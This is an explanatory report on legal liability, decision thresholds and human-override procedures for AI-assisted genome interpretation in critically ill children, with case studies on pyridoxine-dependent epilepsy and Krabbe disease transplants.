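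Laboratories can be negligent too, for instance if they misclassify a variant or fail to report a correction. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*, South Carolina's highest court held that a genetic laboratory can count as a health care provider under the state's malpractice law, which sets a time limit for claims. Families may miss such limits if a laboratory reclassifies a variant years later.

Parents usually have to prove that the error caused the child's death, which may be harder than proving the error. In England, they have to show that the child would more likely than not have survived with full treatment, so liability for a mistake is less likely the sicker the child was. If experts agreed that a wrongly diagnosed child would have had a 40% chance of surviving with full treatment, a claim for her death would normally fail.

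Developers face clearer rules in Europe than in America. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is at least likely. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, and a developer there may argue that the doctor had the final say. That argument will be weaker if the developer knew that doctors could not check the output.

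Several American states have also passed laws on AI in medicine:

| State | In force from | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | January 2025 | A qualified professional, not AI alone, must decide when a health plan denies care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas (SB 1188) | September 2025 | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell the patient |
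| Texas (HB 149) | January 2026 | Providers must disclose the use of AI in care, with more time to do so in an emergency |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review an insurer's denial of care on grounds of medical necessity |

The insurance laws could help the girl's parents if an insurer used software to deny coverage for sequencing or a drug. The first Texas law comes closest to requiring a human check on a genome report, but it does not specify how thorough the review must be. None of the four laws has a special rule for ending life support.

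## Which decisions could follow the AI's output, and what override must remain?

How certain a genetic result must be before a hospital acts on it depends on the action, and the laws on medical AI and on children's treatment don't set that level. A faint suspicion is enough to justify giving a newborn a vitamin that might stop seizures, but not to justify ending a child's life support. Both judgements fit the formula that gave two families different thresholds for ending life support.

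### A threshold for acting

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the formula to medicine in 1975. It compares what a treatment does for a patient who has the disease with what it does to a patient who doesn't. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, call the first the net benefit, *B*, and the second the net harm, *H*. If *p* is the probability of the disease, treating is better on average when

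*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), which is the same as 1 ÷ (1 + *B* ÷ *H*)

If a safe treatment would help a child who has the disease 50 times as much as it would harm a child who doesn't, doctors should start it when the probability of disease is above 1/51, or about 2%. For ending life support, the relevant probability is that treatment can only prolong the child's suffering. If wrongly ending support is 20 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

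Doctors already reason this way without doing the arithmetic. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, such as referring a patient or telling a family that a disease is untreatable.

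People, not the AI, have to set the ratios. Doctors can reasonably set the ratio for a vitamin, but for life support the parents' view should count most. The threshold rises with the ratio, from 91% at a ratio of 10 to 98% at a ratio of 50.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula also assumes that no further test is available. If a blood sample from the father could settle the question by Thursday, a probability of 96% on Tuesday is not yet a reason to end life support, even for parents whose threshold is 95%.

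Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice. If the doctors lower *p* because the disease might turn out to be mild, and the parents then reduce the benefit of stopping for the same reason, they have counted the mild course twice. *B* and *H* should describe what follows if the prognosis is definitely right or definitely wrong, and only *p* should reflect doubt about the prognosis.

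It is very hard to show that predictions for a rare disease are more than 95% reliable. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of getting all of 59 cases right (0.95^59), so even a perfect record needs about 59 cases to be convincing. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* (Matern, Basheeruddin and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 cases of infantile Krabbe disease, a fatal brain disease, among more than 2.7 million newborns in seven American states. At that rate, finding 59 cases would require screening about 14.5 million newborns, or roughly four years of US births.

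### Five decisions

The table applies the formula to five decisions. The last column gives each decision a proposed level on the ladder of authority, from listing candidates (level 1) to closing an option without review (level 5). The ratios are illustrative.

| Decision | Harm if wrong : benefit if right | Threshold | Highest defensible level for the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a specialist or ordering confirmation | 1 : 100 | 1% | 4: triggers the action at once |
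| Starting a low-risk, reversible treatment | 1 : 50 | 2% | 3: goes ahead unless the doctor objects |
| Starting a burdensome treatment | 1 : 1 | 50% | 2: recommends |
| Not offering an escalation | 10 : 1 to 20 : 1 | 91% to 95% | 1: lists possible diagnoses |
| Ending life support | 20 : 1 | 95% | 1: lists possible diagnoses, with no output on the decision itself |

Level 5 is missing because software should not rule out any of these options without a person seeing it do so. A low threshold alone does not justify a high level. The software can act alone on a phone call mainly because someone can easily correct a mistake.

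### Phone calls and vitamins

The laboratory's software can page a geneticist and order a confirmatory test as soon as it finds a plausible cause, because an unnecessary page takes only some of the geneticist's time and an unnecessary test uses only a little of the child's blood. If the software pages so often that the geneticist starts to ignore it, the hospital should raise the threshold for paging. Doctors must still be able to call a specialist when the software has found nothing.

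Doctors should treat some diseases, such as pyridoxine-dependent epilepsy, on weak evidence. This epilepsy causes seizures that vitamin B6 (pyridoxine) usually controls but ordinary drugs don't. *Inborn Errors of Amino Acid Metabolism Revisited* puts the incidence of the most common form, caused by faults in both copies of the gene *ALDH7A1*, at about 1 in 65,000 births. A healthy baby's probability of having the disease is therefore far below 1/51 (about 2%), but a baby with unexplained seizures that two drugs have failed to stop belongs to a much smaller group. If every baby with the disease is in that group, the probability exceeds 1/51 as long as fewer than about 1 in 1,275 newborns have such seizures (65,000 ÷ 51), which is probably the case.

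Doctors test for the disease by injecting 100 mg of pyridoxine while recording the baby's brain activity by EEG, according to *Neonatal Seizures Revisited*. They need oxygen support at hand because the baby may stop breathing. Level 3 therefore suits pyridoxine better than level 4. The order can stand by default, but a doctor has to be at the bedside.

The vitamin pyridoxine often has to be given before a genome result is ready. *Utility and limitations of EEG in the diagnosis and management* describes 13 Norwegian patients whose seizures began at a median age of nine hours. They received their first pyridoxine injection a median of two days after the first seizure. Kingsmore and colleagues report that Rady's institute takes about 36 hours on average to produce a provisional genome result, after preparatory steps that typically take at least 24 hours. *Pyridoxine dependent epilepsies* goes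 further than most practice and proposes that any child up to age three with unexplained seizures be given the vitamin before conventional drugs.

An AI output should therefore count as a reason to start the vitamin, but not as a reason to delay or stop it. A poor response to the first injection isn't enough reason to stop it either. Of 11 Norwegian patients with an EEG recording during an injection, six showed no change in epileptic activity, and one of those six improved only later that day. Doctors can measure α-AASA and pipecolic acid, two substances that build up in the disease, before they stop the vitamin.

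### A transplant for infantile Krabbe disease

Babies with infantile Krabbe disease lack an enzyme that their brains need to maintain the insulation around nerve fibres. They look healthy at birth, deteriorate within months and usually die before age two. A transplant of blood-forming stem cells can slow the disease, but it works best in the first month of life, before symptoms start. Doctors therefore have to decide whether to give a dangerous treatment to a baby who seems well. The evidence comes from newborn screening rather than intensive care.

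New York began screening in 2006, first measuring the enzyme and then reading the gene, *GALC*, if the level was low. Matern and colleagues report that after eight years, only 1.4% of the positive results came from babies with the infantile disease, far below a threshold of 50%. Even parents who considered the benefit of a transplant 20 times its harm would need a probability of almost 5% to choose one.

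A further blood test distinguished infants with the infantile disease by measuring psychosine, a toxic substance that accumulates without the enzyme. *Consensus guidelines for newborn screening, diagnosis and treatment of infantile Krabbe disease* (Kwon, Matern and colleagues, 2018) compared 13 New York infants who all had very low enzyme activity and disease-causing variants in both copies of the gene. The five with the infantile disease had psychosine levels between 28 and 60 nanomoles per litre. The other eight had levels below 3 and had no symptoms after one to nine years, though some may still develop a later form. An AI that classified all 26 variants correctly would have put the two groups in the same class.

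Sequencing can also miss a disease. One baby in Kentucky had a psychosine level of 61, but standard sequencing found only one faulty copy of *GALC*. Another method later found a deletion in the second copy. Doctors acted on the psychosine result without waiting for a genetic explanation, referring the baby on the sixth day of life and performing the transplant on the 24th.

Kwon and colleagues recommend sending a likely case to a transplant centre while confirmatory tests are pending. The centre needs about two weeks to find a donor, examine the baby and give nine days of chemotherapy. An AI output could trigger the referral automatically and recommend the transplant. Doctors and parents would then have several days to reject the recommendation before chemotherapy starts.

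Parents may have good reasons to refuse a transplant. *Survival benefit and immune-related toxicities after hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 small studies of 141 patients of various ages and found that 84% survived and about 7% died of the transplant itself. But only four studies, with 15 patients in total, reported whether neurological function remained stable. In New York, two of the four transplanted infants died and the other two have serious disabilities. Kwon and colleagues include refusing the transplant among the options doctors should explain to families.

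A rule that made transplants depend on the variant's class would also treat similar children differently, because laboratories disagree about some variants. *Homozygosity for a Clinically Significant GALC Haplotype Associated with Late-Infantile Krabbe Disease* (Schecter, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 21 laboratory classifications of one *GALC* variant in ClinVar, ten were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, eight uncertain, and three benign or likely benign. The paper describes a boy with this variant in both copies of the gene, whose brain scans were normal at 15 and 27 months. Shortly before he turned four, a scan showed damage and his psychosine was raised. His doctors gave him a transplant because of these results, not because of the genotype alone. He later needed a second transplant, and at nine he was developing normally, though nobody can know how he would have done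 without treatment.

The same level of authority suits gene therapy. A treatment designed for one variant, like KJ Muldoon's, makes independent confirmation of that variant essential.

### When the output would limit treatment

Kingsmore and colleagues describe a child with end-stage heart muscle disease whose doctors feared that a genetic cause might rule out a heart transplant. The genome result was negative, and the doctors put the child on the waiting list. The negative result was a reasonable ground for offering more treatment because it made the specific problem they feared less likely.

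A false positive could have kept the same child off the list. The threshold for withholding an escalation depends on whether the team can reverse the decision. If doctors can still offer a tracheostomy next week, a ratio of 10 may be enough to decide against it this week. If the child will die tonight without the treatment, withholding it should require the same ratio as ending life support. Donor hearts complicate this because a heart given to a child who will soon die of another disease can't go to someone else. That is a reason to confirm the diagnosis quickly, during the transplant assessment, but it doesn't make an unconfirmed output more reliable.

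A genome result alone can rarely provide the 95% certainty needed to end life support. For the girl with seizures, even a perfect variant classification raised the combined probability from 68% to only 76%. The remaining certainty has to come from brain scans, other laboratory tests and how the child's condition changes over several days. The AI can list diagnoses for people to investigate, but the hospital should switch off any function that recommends for or against continuing life support, because the recommendation would depend on a ratio somebody had chosen, and the parents would have no way of seeing who chose it.

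### An override that people can use

Hospitals have little specific guidance to follow. In early 2024, Kingsmore and colleagues noted that no professional society had issued practice guidelines on rapid sequencing for children in hospital. In December 2025, Cortezzo and colleagues still listed the lack of standardised guidelines for using genetic results in goals-of-care discussions as a limitation. The Krabbe guideline by Kwon and colleagues is a useful model for one disease, but it relied heavily on expert opinion and didn't address AI.

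The procedure below applies to any AI output that could lead to less treatment. Evidence supports some parts of it, and others are proposals.

| Part | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reading | The neurologist and the geneticist each write down a view before seeing the AI's ranking | Experiments in other areas of medicine |
| Laboratory confirmation | A second method confirms the variant, and a test of the parents, an enzyme or a metabolite checks what it means | Professional standards, and follow-up of infants screened for Krabbe disease |
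| Check against the phenotype | The doctors list which signs fit the disease, which don't, and which are missing | Expert opinion |
| Named clinician | One senior doctor can refuse to act on the output | Proposal, though EU law will require similar oversight of some systems |
| Disclosure | Parents learn what the AI did and who checked it | Proposal, consistent with expert advice on openness about genetic results |
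| Second opinion | A specialist outside the team reviews the data without the AI's answer | Proposal, with indirect support from research on independent readers |
| Continued life support | Treatment goes on until the checks are complete | Proposal, based on the threshold |

The named clinician should be able to refuse to follow the AI's output by pointing to a missing check or a sign that doesn't fit, without having to prove the AI wrong. If she had to produce a better diagnosis first, her power to refuse would be useless at night, when she has the least help. The hospital should record her reasons and protect her from criticism for delaying a decision in good faith.

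Any one of the doctors responsible for the child should be able to stop a move to comfort care that depends on the AI output, but no doctor should be able to start one alone. A stubborn doctor could prolong the child's suffering this way, so a refusal should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, unless the doctor has named a further test that could change the decision. If the team still can't agree, the ethics committee can meet the same day.

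A doctor can tell parents about the AI briefly, perhaps by saying that a computer program picked out this gene from millions of genetic differences, that a geneticist has or hasn't yet checked it, and that the father's blood test could still change the answer. Cortezzo and colleagues want families to understand, before testing, how a result might affect the treatments their child can have. They add that formal, validated ways to communicate uncertainty about genetic information don't yet exist, so nobody knows which wording parents understand best.

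### A boy with seizures, from Friday to Wednesday

This invented case shows how the procedure might work over a weekend. At 2 p.m. on a Friday, a nine-hour-old boy has his first seizure. By 8 p.m. two drugs have failed and he is on a ventilator. The doctor sends urine and blood to be tested for α-AASA and pipecolic acid, then injects 100 mg of pyridoxine during an EEG. The EEG doesn't change. She keeps giving him pyridoxine every day because pyridoxine-dependent epilepsy is still possible.

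On Saturday at 8 a.m., 18 hours after the first seizure, the neurologist writes that she suspects a metabolic disease or a faulty ion channel and can't yet predict the outcome. She and a palliative care doctor explain to the parents what the genome test might show and that AI will help interpret it. The father, who is abroad until Monday, joins by phone. The boy and his mother give blood, and the samples reach the laboratory at 2 p.m.

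The provisional result arrives 36 hours later, at 2 a.m. on Monday, when no geneticist is on duty. The software ranks a *KCNQ2* variant first and classes it as likely pathogenic with 6 points, 4 from a computer predictor and 2 for rarity. A generated summary mentions severe epilepsy and a poor neurological outlook. The software marks the result as unreviewed, orders confirmation and a test of the father, and pages a geneticist at a regional centre for 8 a.m.

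At 3 a.m. the boy's blood pressure falls, and a nurse asks whether the team should still increase his treatment. The night doctor increases it. She has authority to continue or escalate treatment on her own, but not to limit it because of the new result. She calls the neurologist, and they agree to try a sodium-channel blocker while monitoring his heart. The drug could help if the *KCNQ2* diagnosis is right, and they can stop it if it doesn't help.

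The geneticist joins by video at 8 a.m. and starts with the boy's signs and the full list of variants, with the AI's ranking hidden. She notes *KCNQ2* as a possibility and notices one clearly harmful variant in *ALDH7A1*. The software ranked that variant 14th because the disease requires harmful variants in both copies of the gene. Since short-read sequencing can miss deletions, she asks the laboratory to look for one in the other copy. The father lands that afternoon and gives blood.

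On Tuesday at 8 a.m., the metabolic laboratory reports high α-AASA. The father carries the *KCNQ2* variant, and his mother is certain he never had seizures as a baby. By 2 p.m. a second method has found the *ALDH7A1* deletion. The boy has pyridoxine-dependent epilepsy, and his seizures have been easing since Sunday. He may still have learning difficulties, but the vitamin he received on Friday was the right treatment. If the doctors had acted on Monday's report alone, they could have ended life support for a child with a treatable disease.

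The procedure must also allow the opposite outcome. The same report could have arrived on Monday, but with normal α-AASA, neither parent a carrier, the geneticist independently choosing *KCNQ2*, a scan showing extensive brain damage, and every drug failing. If an outside specialist had agreed, the parents could reasonably have chosen comfort care on Wednesday at 2 p.m., two and a half days after the report arrived.

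### Waiting prolongs suffering

The obvious objection is that two and a half days on a ventilator can be cruel to a child who will die anyway. This is true for some children, and the formula can show when it outweighs the risk of a mistake. Let *R* be the harm of wrongly ending life support divided by the benefit of rightly ending it. Suppose a test will settle the prognosis, and waiting for it uses up a share *s* of the suffering that stopping now would spare. Ending support now is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *R* on average, and waiting is worth *p* × (1 − *s*). Waiting is therefore better when

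*s* < (1 − *p*) × *R* ÷ *p*

With *R* at 20, the results are:

| Probability of a hopeless course | Waiting is better if it uses up less than |
|---|---|
| 96% | 83% of the spared suffering |
| 99% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

If stopping now would spare a child 30 days of suffering, waiting three days loses 10% of that benefit. By this calculation, the family should wait at 96% or 99% certainty but not at 99.9%. The calculation assumes that the test is perfect and the child survives the wait, so a less informative test would justify less waiting. It supports waiting for one decisive result, but not ordering test after test because the team can't face the decision.

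Parents also don't need a genome result to end life support. If the child's condition alone already makes comfort care a reasonable choice, they can choose it while the AI output is still unconfirmed, as long as the doctors make sure the output wasn't the deciding factor. Cortezzo and colleagues note that geneticists can advise on preserving samples before a death, so that the family can still get an answer later. Whatever the family decides, the child should have full relief of pain and distress during the wait for confirmation. If the doctors can't relieve it, the default of continuing life support no longer applies.

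### Weak evidence can also lead to harmful treatment

A threshold of 2% means that up to 50 children may get a treatment for each one it helps. This is acceptable for a single dose of pyridoxine, but a program that covers thousands of diseases could suggest a "harmless" treatment for many of them. If ten treatments each have a 2% chance of helping, the chance that any of them helps is at most 20%, while the injections, side effects and interactions add up. Doctors should judge the whole list together and set a date to stop each treatment unless there is a reason to continue.

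Improvement after a treatment can also mislead. *Pyridoxine-dependent and other pyridoxine-responsive epilepsies* distinguishes children with a confirmed genetic cause from those whose seizures responded to pyridoxine (vitamin B6) but who have no confirmed genetic cause. A child in the second group may not need the vitamin for life, and high doses over many years can damage nerves. If doctors take the response as proof of the diagnosis, they may stop looking for the real cause.

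For burdensome treatments, the objection is a good reason to keep the threshold high. Some members of the American committee that considered national screening for Krabbe disease worried that doctors might give transplants to unaffected infants. Matern and colleagues reply that no evidence supported this worry and that relying on psychosine would virtually eliminate false positives. The disagreement was mostly about screening, but an AI system that recommended transplants based on genotype alone would make their worry much more realistic.

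### A flat ban, or more automation?

A hospital would find it hard to ban AI from decisions about critically ill children. Kingsmore and colleagues report that laboratories now universally use AI to read the DNA letters and detect variants, so a complete ban would rule out rapid sequencing itself. A ban would, however, replace all these rules with a simple one, and no family would have to wonder whether software had influenced their child's death.

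Banning only AI interpretation would be feasible but would delay results. According to Kingsmore and colleagues, experts need about ten hours to interpret a genome by hand, compared with 40 minutes for AI. A child with a treatable disease would wait more than nine extra hours, or longer if the only geneticist was asleep. The hospital also couldn't limit the ban to children who might have their life support withdrawn, because on the first day it doesn't know who they are. A narrower ban on AI recommendations about life support would avoid these problems.

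The case for more automation is stronger than it may seem. Kingsmore and colleagues expect AI to cut the laboratory director's work about tenfold in roughly 90% of cases by presenting a short list with the evidence, while people still interpret the rest by hand. A bolder scheme would release results in the easy 90% of cases without any review. This would help hospitals that have no geneticist and apply the same rules to every child.

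A laboratory that handles 1,000 children a year might release 900 reports this way, of which 9 name the wrong disease. If a geneticist spent an hour on each report, she would need 900 hours, and if she caught 6 of the errors, she would have spent 150 hours for each one caught. A hospital short of specialists might decide that she could do more good elsewhere, or it could choose which reports she reviews first according to the treatment decisions that depend on them. If doctors are considering limiting treatment for 100 of the 900 children, she can review those 100 reports in 100 hours, before anyone discusses them with the parents. The other 800 can go out sooner, marked as unreviewed, and she can check them later.

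The selection should not depend on the AI's confidence, because confident mistakes would then escape review. Kingsmore and colleagues point out that nobody has adequately studied how often positive and negative results of rapid sequencing are right, and they call for prospective comparisons of AI with manual interpretation. If such studies showed very low error rates in critically ill children, hospitals could reasonably automate more of the classification, but they would still have to ask the parents about the ratio.
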